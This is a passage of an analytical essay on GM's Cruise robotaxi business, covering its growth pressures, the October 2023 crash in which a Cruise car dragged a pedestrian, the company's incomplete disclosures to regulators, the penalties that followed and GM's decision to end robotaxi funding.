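GM and Cruise had promised investors rapid growth. In February 2022 Barra told shareholders that the public launch brought Cruise closer to $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade, Fortune (2022) reported. Vogt predicted a million cars by 2030. For comparison, there were about 8,000 robotaxis worldwide in 2026. The public target for 2025 was $1 billion in revenue. One former insider told Mathews that Cruise also had an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023.

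At $10.50 a ride, earning $150 million a year would have taken about 39,000 rides a day. Each of the 400 cars would have had to complete one every 15 minutes, day and night, without stopping to charge. At 20 rides per car per day, Cruise would have needed nearly 2,000 cars. Longer trips, higher fares or its delivery work for Walmart would have reduced that number, but the goal would still have required several times as many cars as Cruise ever had on the road.

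### Whether the cars were ready

On 19 May 2022, two weeks before the commission voted, someone claiming to work at Cruise wrote to it. According to Automotive News' *Cruise accused of ‘chaotic’ safety culture by alleged whistleblower* (2022), the writer alleged that a documented safety concern had gone unaddressed for six months, and that Cruise hid crash information from employees working on critical safety systems. The writer also said that cars regularly got stuck in traffic, alone or in groups, and that Cruise sometimes had to tow them away because remote assistance could not move them. The writer concluded that "employees generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public", but that they were afraid to admit it "because of expectations from leadership and investors".

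The letter links Cruise's funding to the readiness of its cars more directly than any other account, but it is weak evidence. The Wall Street Journal could not verify that the writer worked at Cruise, according to Smart Cities Dive. The writer also acknowledged that Vogt encouraged employees to raise safety concerns. Cruise responded by citing a survey of more than 2,000 employees from that April, in which 94% of respondents agreed that safety was a top priority. That result doesn't rebut the letter, because an employee can believe that a company cares about safety and still think its cars need another year of work.

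The complaint about stranded cars was accurate. In April 2022 a Cruise car blocked a fire engine that was on its way to a fire in which people were hurt. On 28 June several Cruise cars stopped together at a junction and blocked traffic until employees removed them.

Mathews interviewed 11 former employees and contract workers, who disagreed about whether Cruise had launched too soon. One said that the cars "were not ready" and that an internal database contained too many "unwanted public interactions", such as cars freezing in the middle of a four-way stop. Another thought Cruise had been close but had launched "a little bit too early". A third insisted that Cruise had "thoroughly tested" the cars before the 2022 launch, in billions of simulated miles, on private tracks and over tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. That employee added that in 2022 even small problems led Cruise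 to shrink its fleet or stop it.

Both sides may be right about different periods. Testing that was adequate for a few closely watched cars might not have been adequate for several hundred, and the internal arguments became more heated in 2023 as the fleet grew. The person who mentioned the $150 million goal also told Mathews that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment, and the account comes from that one unnamed person. If it is accurate, Cruise's safety threshold in 2023 depended heavily on the judgement of the executive who was promising growth to investors.

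In June 2022 a Cruise car collided with a Toyota Prius that was driving in a bus lane, and people were hurt. Several former employees told The New York Times that some employees suggested avoiding streets with bus lanes for a while, but Vogt refused because he wanted the cars to keep driving on those streets until they had mastered them. Cruise later changed its software to make such crashes less likely, but until then its passengers and other road users bore the risk.

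### The permit vote and the fire truck

In December 2022 Cruise (2022) applied to the commission to expand its driverless service, and San Francisco's emergency services objected. By August 2023 city agencies had counted nearly 75 incidents in which self-driving cars interfered with rescue work, according to WPR's *Driverless car startup Cruise’s no good, terrible year*. Cars had, for instance, driven through emergency tape, run over fire hoses and blocked fire stations. The count covers more than one company and isn't adjusted for distance driven, so it can't show how Cruise compared with Waymo or with human drivers. But it includes incidents that crash statistics miss. A robotaxi that delays a fire engine may harm people in a burning building without hitting anyone.

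The commission nevertheless voted 3 to 1 on 10 August to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, as Fortune (2023) reported. The state still had no minimum performance standard for Cruise's cars to meet.

Seven days later a passenger in a Cruise robotaxi was injured when the car collided with a fire truck responding to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet immediately, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, while the agency investigated. Cruise agreed, and later changed how its cars detect sirens. If Cruise had reduced or stopped its own fleet over small problems in 2022, its behaviour had changed, because this time it cut the fleet only after a regulator asked. That comparison rests on one former employee's memory and one incident, but it is one of the few signs that, as Cruise grew, it tolerated more serious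 problems before taking cars off the road.

### Vogt's argument for speed

Vogt argued that delaying self-driving cars would lead to more deaths because human drivers kill so many people. Former employees told The New York Times that this was why he wanted to enter as many markets as possible, as fast as possible. One told Mathews that Vogt talked about road deaths at almost every company meeting. TechYes reported that Cruise bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying "human drivers are terrible".

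Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known version of this argument in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the technology would spread and improve, the earlier introduction nearly always saved more lives, and could save hundreds of thousands more over several decades. Even slightly safer cars prevent some deaths while engineers improve them, and experience on the road may speed up the improvement.

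The argument depends on the cars already being safer than human drivers when they launch. Early figures from Cruise and Waymo suggested that their cars crashed less often than human drivers. But Cruise had driven only a few million miles without a safety driver, far too few to show that its cars caused fewer deaths.

Cruise's fleet was also far too small to save many lives directly. If 400 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, human drivers covering the same distance would kill about one person every five years, so even perfect cars could have saved only about that many. Vogt's argument works only if expanding quickly in 2023 would get millions of people using driverless cars sooner. It could instead delay this if a bad crash led regulators to stop the service or frightened the public away. Cruise could also have learned a great deal on difficult streets with safety drivers still in the cars,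 although that would have cost more and given investors less evidence of progress.

Putting an unready car on the road also raises a problem of fairness, because the people it injures are not the people better cars may save ten years later, and pedestrians have not agreed to take that risk for others' benefit.

### What set the pace

SoftBank's instalment explains little of why Cruise hurried. Cruise had still not claimed the money more than two years after the planned launch date, and most of the fleet's growth came after GM had bought SoftBank out.

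Pressure to keep GM's support is a more plausible explanation. A founder of another self-driving company argues on the blog apperceptive that Cruise expanded to show nervous investors a rising revenue graph because it had run out of time for testing, or believed it had. The fares were trivial beside the costs, so they would have been useful mainly as proof of progress, which makes the expansion a form of window dressing. One former employee told Mathews of a constant feeling that "GM expects us to produce". Argo's closure in October 2022 had also given Cruise's employees a reason to worry.

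But the blogger was inferring from outside the company, and there is no direct evidence that Cruise's managers feared closure as Uber's did. GM was increasing its spending and had publicly committed itself to Cruise, which should have made it easier for Cruise to delay for safety. Yet Cruise expanded much faster after GM took over SoftBank's commitment.

Competition with Waymo could have produced the same hurry without financial pressure. Waymo had started offering rides in San Francisco in August 2021, and The New York Times reported that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft, its smaller rival. The former employee who felt GM's expectations also remembered the feeling that "Waymo is better than us". Wansley, the law professor who wrote *Moonshots*, told the newspaper that Vogt's willingness to take risks and move quickly explained both Cruise's success and its mistakes.

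Vogt's own argument explains the bus-lane decision better than a search for revenue does. He said the cars needed the practice, and avoiding a few streets for a while would have cost Cruise very little in fares. The expansion to other cities is harder to explain as practice. By the autumn of 2023 Cruise was operating in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami as well as San Francisco, where its cars still had trouble with emergency vehicles. The new cities brought more customers and a lead over Waymo but did little to solve that problem.

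If the internal $150 million goal was real, it is the strongest evidence that financial targets influenced the pace. GM promised in its annual report that safety would "continue to be the gating metric" as Cruise grew, meaning that the fleet would expand only when it was safe. But a year-end revenue target required Cruise to have a certain number of cars on the road by a certain date, before anyone could know how well a fleet that size would drive.

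## The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023 and what the company disclosed

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of how the car had behaved and partly because Cruise had not told the agency about the dragging.

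Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash. Cruise (2024) made both reports public the following January in a filing to the CPUC, with many passages of Exponent's report blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline.

### The crash, second by second

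The Cruise car, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan beside it to its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. The pedestrian then began to cross on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Cruise car's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 before | 5.5 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk |
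| 5.3 before | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| 4.7 before | 15 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic |
| 2.9 before | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 0.78 before | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0.25 before | 19.1 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The Cruise car hits her, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
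| 1.78 after | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 after | Up to 7.7 | It moves off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 after | 0 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that speeding up may have broken California's road rules, which require a driver to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would have had more time to stop when the Nissan threw her back into the Cruise car's lane.

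The software was tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and it predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the software did not consider that they might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. Cruise staff later called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman (2024) disagreed in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, because it is quite foreseeable that a car will sometimes throw a pedestrian into another lane. Even if engineers can't predict where the pedestrian will land, they can make a self-driving car slow down when a collision is about to happen beside it.

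Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her completely if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. The car reacted about half a second after she landed. Any system needs some time to recognise what its sensors have detected, so the delay doesn't prove that the car could have stopped once she was in front of it. But the Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that last chance to avoid her. Exponent nevertheless concluded in its summary that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. In its public statement about the two reports, Cruise dropped the qualification and wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her".

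A human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent estimated that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking to a stop would then have taken more than a second. Koopman objected that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison. Exponent excused the car's late braking by comparing it with a human driver, although the industry often argues that its cars will be safer because they react faster than people.

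The comparison with a human driver does not excuse the dragging, because Exponent also concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without finding out what had happened.

### Why the car moved again

After a fault or a collision, a driverless car tries to reach a stopped state that engineers and regulators call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the risk may not be minimal, because the engineering standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. A car can reach that state by stopping where it is or by pulling over first, and either can be the more dangerous choice.

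Cruise's software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over by estimating how serious the collision was. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, while a side collision led the car to pull over into the outermost lane. Just before impact, the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view, leaving little of the pedestrian visible except one raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software classified the impact as a side collision.

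A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still even after the software misjudged the impact.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but did not identify or track them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

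The car requested remote assistance, but its software did not require it to wait for a reply, and it stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already dragging the pedestrian. One of them later recalled seeing her "flung onto hood" and said that "you could see and hear the bumps".

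The dragging resulted from a design choice as well as a sensing error. Cruise had programmed its cars to treat any object other than a vehicle as a possible person when responding to a collision, and to pull over after some side collisions without human approval. Together, these rules allowed a car that might have just hit someone to drive on before a human had looked at the scene. A rule that made the car wait would have prevented the dragging despite both software mistakes.

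Moving a car out of a traffic lane makes sense because another vehicle may hit it there or an ambulance may need to pass. Koopman infers that Cruise "possibly" programmed the immediate pullover in response to complaints about stranded cars. San Francisco had made many such complaints. In the parts of its report that Cruise did not redact, Exponent gives no reason beyond getting the car away from traffic. If Koopman is right, Cruise's attempt to fix a publicly embarrassing safety problem helped to cause another.

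Koopman also thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons. A safety driver would very probably have prevented the dragging, and might have slowed the car before the first impact. But neither investigation examined why Cruise removed the driver or what evidence it relied on, so his view of its motives is also an inference.

### What Cruise's staff knew by morning

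Cruise first classed the crash as a minor collision and took two hours to upgrade it to the most serious category. It then alerted up to 200 more employees, who joined an online "war room". Staff abandoned the company's written instructions for such an emergency, reportedly because they were "too manually intensive".

The people in the war room soon focused almost entirely on news coverage. Early articles blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. A fire department statement did not mention it either. Cruise's managers had a legitimate complaint, because the company had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first. One vice president wrote that the company was "under siege" and "drowning". At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a press statement that Vogt had helped write. It described the Nissan's role but did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive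 evidence that any Cruise employee knew that night about the dragging.

Some of Cruise's contractors had reason to suspect the dragging. One who went to the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car and took more than 100 photographs and videos, which were in a company database by 2:23 a.m. A 45-second video that showed the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system sent no notification about it for another four hours.

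At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted the first message about the dragging in the war room channel, which had 77 employees in it. He had studied the remote assistance data and wrote that the car had driven forward one or two car lengths after first stopping. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car at the time, and Wood replied that he believed so.

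More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where staff discussed the dragging. During the meeting, Gil West, the chief operating officer, told Vogt and other senior managers that the car had moved again. According to programmer and blogger Dan Luu's notes on the investigation, Vogt replied by proposing a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, which he thought "might be quite powerful".

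At 6:45 a.m. the senior managers considered correcting the press statement and decided against it. One participant said they feared losing credibility if they edited it. Another employee understood that the managers were inclined not to share anything more "unless we're backed into a corner".

Well into that afternoon, the communications team kept showing reporters a video that ended when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, and kept telling them that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting her. Staff didn't know that statement was false when they drafted it shortly after midnight, but senior members of the team knew by the time the team gave it to several of the reporters.

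### The decision to keep driving

At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety staff showed the senior managers a chart of the car's movements. They asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had a quick software fix to help its cars detect pedestrians underneath them or outside the area immediately around them. Vogt and West refused because they thought the evidence did not justify a shutdown, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

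Cruise counted the crash as its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles. With one event in five million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles. Vogt may have been right that such a crash was extremely rare, but Cruise had driven far too few miles to show it.

The engineers' question also depended on more than how often such a crash would happen. Cruise now knew that its cars could drive off with a person underneath, and it could fix the fault quickly. A month later it told NHTSA that it had developed an update that would have kept the car still. Uber had stopped its test cars the day after its fatal crash, whereas Cruise kept its driverless service running for another three weeks.

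The episode showed that Cruise staff were willing to propose stopping the fleet and could take the proposal directly to the chief executive, but could not stop it themselves. The two people who had the authority to do so were also responsible for the fleet's growth.

### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise contacted officials within hours of the crash and met four groups of them on 3 October. Its staff planned to describe the crash briefly, play the 45-second video and wait for questions. They did not plan to mention the dragging unless somebody asked. Several told Quinn Emanuel they expected the video to "speak for itself".

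| Meeting on 3 October | What officials saw | Did they discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | Part of the video, which kept freezing | No |
| DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, several times | Yes, after officials asked |

Wood played the video from his home computer, over a poor internet connection. At the NHTSA meeting he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. While preparing for that meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly". After the meeting, a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon but did not point out what the agency had missed.

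The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who were there told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had shown the full version, though one agreed with the DMV. A forensic examination of Wood's computer could not determine which version Wood had shown. Two interviewees said they had heard that a Cruise participant was relieved afterwards, and one recalled the words "we dodged a bullet". This evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with the staff taking no action next.

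At the last meeting of the day, the video played properly and officials understood it. A city official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it was. Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting had never seen the full video before, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning". But the city had no power over Cruise's permits, and the DMV only learned of the dragging later, from another government agency.

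Forbes first reported the dragging on 6 October, quoting a San Francisco politician. Its reporter had asked Cruise about it the day before, and the company chose not to answer because it wanted to avoid another round of news stories.

### Two incomplete federal reports

NHTSA's crash-reporting order required Cruise to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed its first report on the afternoon of 3 October. The paralegal who drafted it said he did not know about the dragging. The report needed approval from two people, including the deputy general counsel, who did know about the dragging, but nobody discussed adding it.

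The same paralegal prepared the second report, due ten days after the crash. He asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, particularly the pedestrian's condition. One replied "unfortunately no", referring only to her condition. The paralegal took this to answer both questions and reported to NHTSA that there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have checked the report.

Only the third report, in early November, mentioned that the car had pulled the pedestrian forward. One of Cruise's lawyers still thought this detail unnecessary, but General Motors urged Cruise to include it and the chief legal officer agreed.

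These details make it less likely that Cruise deliberately planned to deceive NHTSA, since it had already sent the agency the video. They also show that senior staff gave little attention to a legal duty while personally approving press statements.

### The suspension

On 10 October, the DMV asked Cruise for a full video. Three days later, Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation that left out the low front camera views, which captured the impact and the dragging most clearly. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day, ten days after the original meeting.

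At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV official said that Cruise had misled the agency, and a highway patrol official told the company it had a duty to volunteer such information. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The investigation covered four incidents, two of which had appeared only on social media.

Vogt called the head of the DMV on the morning of 24 October to try to prevent a suspension, but the DMV announced it shortly afterwards. The DMV gave two reasons in its order. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's other driverless cars might also respond unsafely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had hindered the DMV's oversight by failing to disclose the second movement. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Within days it also stopped its driverless service in every other city.

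Koopman thinks the suspension was arguably more a response to the missing information than to the crash. The timing supports him, as the DMV suspended the permits eight days after its officials accused Cruise of misleading them. But the order cites both reasons, and the DMV might have acted sooner if Cruise had told it everything on 3 October. Cruise's managers may have feared this, although Quinn Emanuel quotes no message that shows it.

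### What the two investigations left out

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. It found that the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours, which it was unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the dragging from the DMV.

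That argument is strong against an organised cover-up, but weaker against the possibility that individual employees noticed what the regulators had missed and were content not to correct them. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, so it heard only one side of the disputed meetings. It also did not interview some contractors, including remote assistance staff, because it learned of them only after Cruise had dismissed many employees. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that it resolved ambiguities in Cruise's favour.

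Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, judged the company's treatment of the public more harshly. He wrote that Cruise misled reporters, and at some point began to do so intentionally, regardless of what happened in its meetings with regulators. Messages from the morning of 3 October show that managers discussed correcting the statement and decided not to, which supports his view.

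Smith also noticed that Quinn Emanuel quoted Cruise's internal messages at length but wrote nothing about General Motors' internal discussions and almost nothing about the two companies' dealings with each other. Cruise released its own lawyers' messages from the month after the crash but kept its privileged communications with General Motors confidential.

Quinn Emanuel did not examine the safety of Cruise's cars or its safety processes, and Exponent excluded the company's safety systems and culture, so both left out what matters most for judging Cruise's safety threshold. Neither firm established who had approved the pullover rule, whether Cruise had ever analysed the danger of moving with someone under the car, or what evidence had persuaded the company to run its cars without a driver.

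### Ordinary behaviour for a technology company?

Luu thinks the behaviour Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and that most large ones would probably have been less open than Cruise. He attributes the shock to a difference in culture. Industries with a long history of fatal accidents expect a company to investigate and disclose its failures in detail, while software companies seldom publish anything comparable.

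This is one experienced observer's opinion, and he does not compare how different companies handled similar events. But if he is right, Cruise's finances are not needed to explain its silence. Managers who had learned to handle bad news in the software industry might have behaved the same way at a profitable company. They would still have been applying those habits to a car that had injured someone, where missing information could affect other people's safety.

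### What the record shows about money

Quinn Emanuel's account documents Cruise's intense concern with its reputation. Staff counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 mentions on social media. The account does not discuss Cruise's funding, revenue targets or investors. On commercial matters, it mentions only that Cruise charged for driverless rides and wanted to expand.

The absence of any mention of money is only weak evidence that money played no part. Nobody asked Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's finances, and the messages most likely to mention them, between Cruise and General Motors, remained confidential.

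Cruise probably did not keep its cars on the road to avoid losing fares. Even at 20 rides per car per day, grounding the whole fleet for a week would have lost it about $600,000 in fares, roughly what General Motors was spending on Cruise every two or three hours.

Cruise's plans to expand are a more plausible motive. The head of the DMV was at Cruise's offices on 3 October because the two sides had already arranged to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco. Two weeks later, a DMV official indicated that the agency wanted to finish with the crash before considering the expansion. Cruise therefore had a commercial reason to make the crash seem unimportant. But its staff would have wanted to correct unfair headlines even without growth targets, and no quoted message connects that wish to the expansion plans.

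The crash also exposes a weakness in Klein and Leffler's argument that a firm takes care to protect its future profits. Those profits depend on what outsiders believe, so a valuable reputation gives a company a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide the worst part of an accident once it has happened. Concealment was unlikely to work in this case, because firefighters and police were at the scene and there were dozens of photographs. One Cruise engineer wrote afterwards that it had been "predictable" that the DMV would work out what had happened.

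Fortune (2024) reports that General Motors, which had the most money at stake, largely left Cruise alone before the crash. GM's one documented intervention in Cruise's reports to NHTSA was to urge fuller disclosure, after Cruise had already lost its permits.

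## Penalties, reform and closure at Cruise, 2023 to 2024

GM had put about $10 billion into Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding robotaxis. The three fines that public authorities imposed over the October 2023 crash totaled $2.1 million, which is what GM was spending on Cruise every eight hours at the time of the crash.

### What the crash cost, and who imposed each cost

| Date | Imposed or agreed by | Cost to Cruise |
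|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of its driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recall of all 950 cars for a software update |
| Late 2023 | GM and Cruise | Loss of its chief executive and nine other employees, many of them senior; about 900 further job cuts, or 24% of staff |
| Early 2024 | GM | $1 billion less in its annual budget |
| By May 2024 | Cruise and the injured pedestrian | A reported $8 million to $12 million |
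| June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, and at least two years of extra reporting |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000, and three years of supervision |
| December 2024 | GM | The end of robotaxi funding |

The CPUC fined Cruise the legal maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. When the judge asked at a hearing why Cruise should pay less than the maximum, the company's president, Craig Glidden, raised the offer on the spot, Local News Matters reported. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024).

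NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its first two crash reports. The *Consent Order* doesn't explain how NHTSA set the amount. But the law counts each day of non-compliance as a separate violation, and Cruise took 31 days to correct the first report and 23 to correct the second. At the maximum daily penalty that NHTSA quoted in 2025, those 54 days come to almost exactly $1.5 million. If the agency did count this way, the fine was small because the legal limit was low, not because NHTSA was lenient.

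The criminal case against Cruise was serious, even though the fine was only $500,000. Prosecutors charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they will not pursue the charge if Cruise keeps certain promises for three years. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In admitting intent, Cruise went further than Quinn Emanuel's findings, although a company may accept a charge it could have fought when a trial would cost more than the fine. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing those findings and for no longer employing the people responsible.

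The payment to the pedestrian was roughly four to six times as large as all three fines together. The stoppage cost far more. General Motors reported that Cruise recorded $529 million in restructuring charges for 2023 after it took its cars off the road, about 250 times the fines combined. Cruise recorded another $631 million in 2024 when it indefinitely delayed the Origin, a van with no steering wheel or pedals, and $522 million when GM ended the robotaxi programme. How much of the two later charges can be attributed to the crash depends on why GM made those decisions.

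The lost fares were small. The suspension was expensive because it stopped Cruise from growing, and nearly all of the company's value depended on growth. A former employee told Mathews that GM was offering $11 to $12 per Cruise share in early 2024, down from about $25 at the end of 2023. The legal limits on fines do not apply to a suspension, whose cost rises with the company's expected earnings. California's regulators could therefore make a strong threat even though the CPUC's largest possible fine was trivial.

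### How the reforms changed the incentives

In February 2024 Cruise hired Steve Kenner, formerly Ford's global director of automotive safety, as its chief safety officer. Mathews reported that he could veto every step of the return to the road, including putting cars out with human drivers. The New York Times reported that Kenner and Cruise's two presidents all had to agree, which would also have let him block a launch. On the day after the crash, safety staff had only been able to ask whether to ground the fleet. Kenner still had no power to make GM keep funding Cruise during a delay.

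GM also took much closer control. It had held four of the seven seats on Cruise's board before the crash, but had let Cruise's managers deal with regulators. After the crash it made Glidden, GM's general counsel, one of Cruise's two presidents. As of May 2024, GM's head of product safety had attended all of Kenner's meetings with NHTSA. GM sold 2.7 million vehicles in the United States that year, all regulated by NHTSA, so it had more to lose from the agency's distrust than Cruise alone did. But closer control also meant that GM's executives were comparing Cruise with everything else they could spend the money on.

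Cruise stopped giving employees shares and paid them only in cash. In April 2024 GM bought employees' shares for the last time, and nearly all the share awards that staff had not yet earned became rights to cash payments. This removed a personal reason for staff to hurry, but also a reason to be careful. A crash had just halved the value of employees' shares, whereas staff with fixed cash payments would lose less from another crash unless it closed the company.

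The $1 billion budget cut also had mixed effects. Cruise's operating loss, excluding restructuring charges, fell from $2.70 billion in 2023 to $1.70 billion in 2024, so each further year of testing cost GM less. The earlier illustration assumed that another year of testing would reduce the chance of a ruinous crash by five percentage points. On that assumption, if funding is secure, the cut lowers the future value above which waiting is worthwhile for Cruise from $54 billion to $34 billion. But if the managers also begin to see a 2% chance that GM will stop paying during that year, the threshold rises to about $57 billion, slightly higher than before the cut.

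They had grounds for that fear. *General Motors has sliced Cruise's budget by $1B* (Mathews, 2024) reported that GM was conducting a "strategic review" of Cruise and considering outside investors. Paul Jacobson, GM's chief financial officer, wanted to keep the "urgency" of developing the technology while spending with more discipline.

### Signs that Cruise behaved differently

Cruise was testing in 15 cities before the crash, according to The New York Times. It restarted in only one, Phoenix, in April 2024. People drove a handful of cars there for a month to learn the local roads, and on 13 May Cruise began testing the automated system again, with two safety drivers in each car. It hoped to offer driverless rides in one city by the end of the year but had not when GM withdrew.

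There is also some evidence that Cruise became more open. It reviewed all its past crash reports to NHTSA and added missing details about the automated system's role to four of them, none involving a severe injury. NHTSA had not asked about those four reports. Admitting that they were incomplete was the opposite of how Cruise's staff behaved in October 2023, though Cruise was trying to settle with the agency when it did so.

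None of this shows that Cruise's safety threshold would have stayed high under pressure. With its driverless permits suspended in California and federal investigations open, the company had little choice but to go slowly. Kenner and his colleagues described his veto to reporters in May 2024 but gave no example of his using it. The real test would have been whether he could block a launch that GM had promised to investors.

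To collect better evidence, NHTSA ordered Cruise to report every 90 days on the measurements it used to judge safety, including the levels it had to reach before expanding and the levels at which it would shrink its operations. Companies normally keep such thresholds private. NHTSA signed the order on 26 September 2024, so the first of these reports was due around 25 December, but GM announced on 10 December that it was ending the robotaxi programme.

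### GM's reasons for leaving

General Motors' *GM to refocus autonomous driving development on personal vehicles* (2024) attributes the change to the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand Cruise's robotaxi business and an "increasingly competitive" market. GM planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own to work on Super Cruise, a system for privately owned cars that steers on certain roads while the driver watches. The company expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

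Jacobson told analysts that GM had talked to potential investors but that none of the options suited its shareholders, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. He said Cruise was spending about $2 billion a year. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, said that running a robotaxi fleet "is not our core business and is very expensive", according to Popular Science's *GM is killing Cruise robotaxis*.

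KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* reported that Cruise had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, on less than $500 million in revenue. Even that revenue figure overstates what the taxi business earned. Cruise's reported revenue rose to $257 million in 2024, when its driverless service was not running, and GM's accounts reclassify most of that $257 million as interest and other income from outside the business.

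The announcement surprised Cruise's staff, one of whom told Reuters that they had been working on getting cars back on the road. GM bought preferred shares in Cruise from other investors that month for what it called an "insignificant amount". SoftBank had sold its stake at a profit less than three years earlier. In February 2025 GM bought the last outside shares and began to wind down the robotaxi business.

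### Whether the crash or the cost ended Cruise

Reuters' *GM's Cruise exit turns focus on challenges of scaling robotaxis* (2024) stated that Cruise was "unable to recover" from the crash. The timing gives this claim some support. On the morning of 24 October 2023, hours before the DMV suspended the permits, Barra told analysts about Cruise's plans to expand. GM had been increasing its spending on Cruise until then, but within months it cut that spending by $1 billion.

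GM funded Cruise for another 14 months after the crash, though some investors in the industry had expected it to close the company. It replaced the management and approved a return to the road. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, also gave weight to the cost, quoting the consultant Richard Bishop, who thought Cruise could have built a large fleet but that profits were "way out there with a lot of uncertainty". Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Tech Brew that the success of Waymo and Tesla had made GM see Cruise as a "money pit", and that investors were increasingly pressing GM to close it or cut its costs.

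Argo is the best evidence that cost alone could have led GM to close Cruise. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022 for much the same reasons that GM gave, although no comparable crash had stopped its work. Uber kept its self-driving unit for more than two and a half years after a fatal crash before giving it up. The comparison with Argo isn't perfect, because Cruise was already charging for driverless rides and was a serious rival to Waymo until October 2023.

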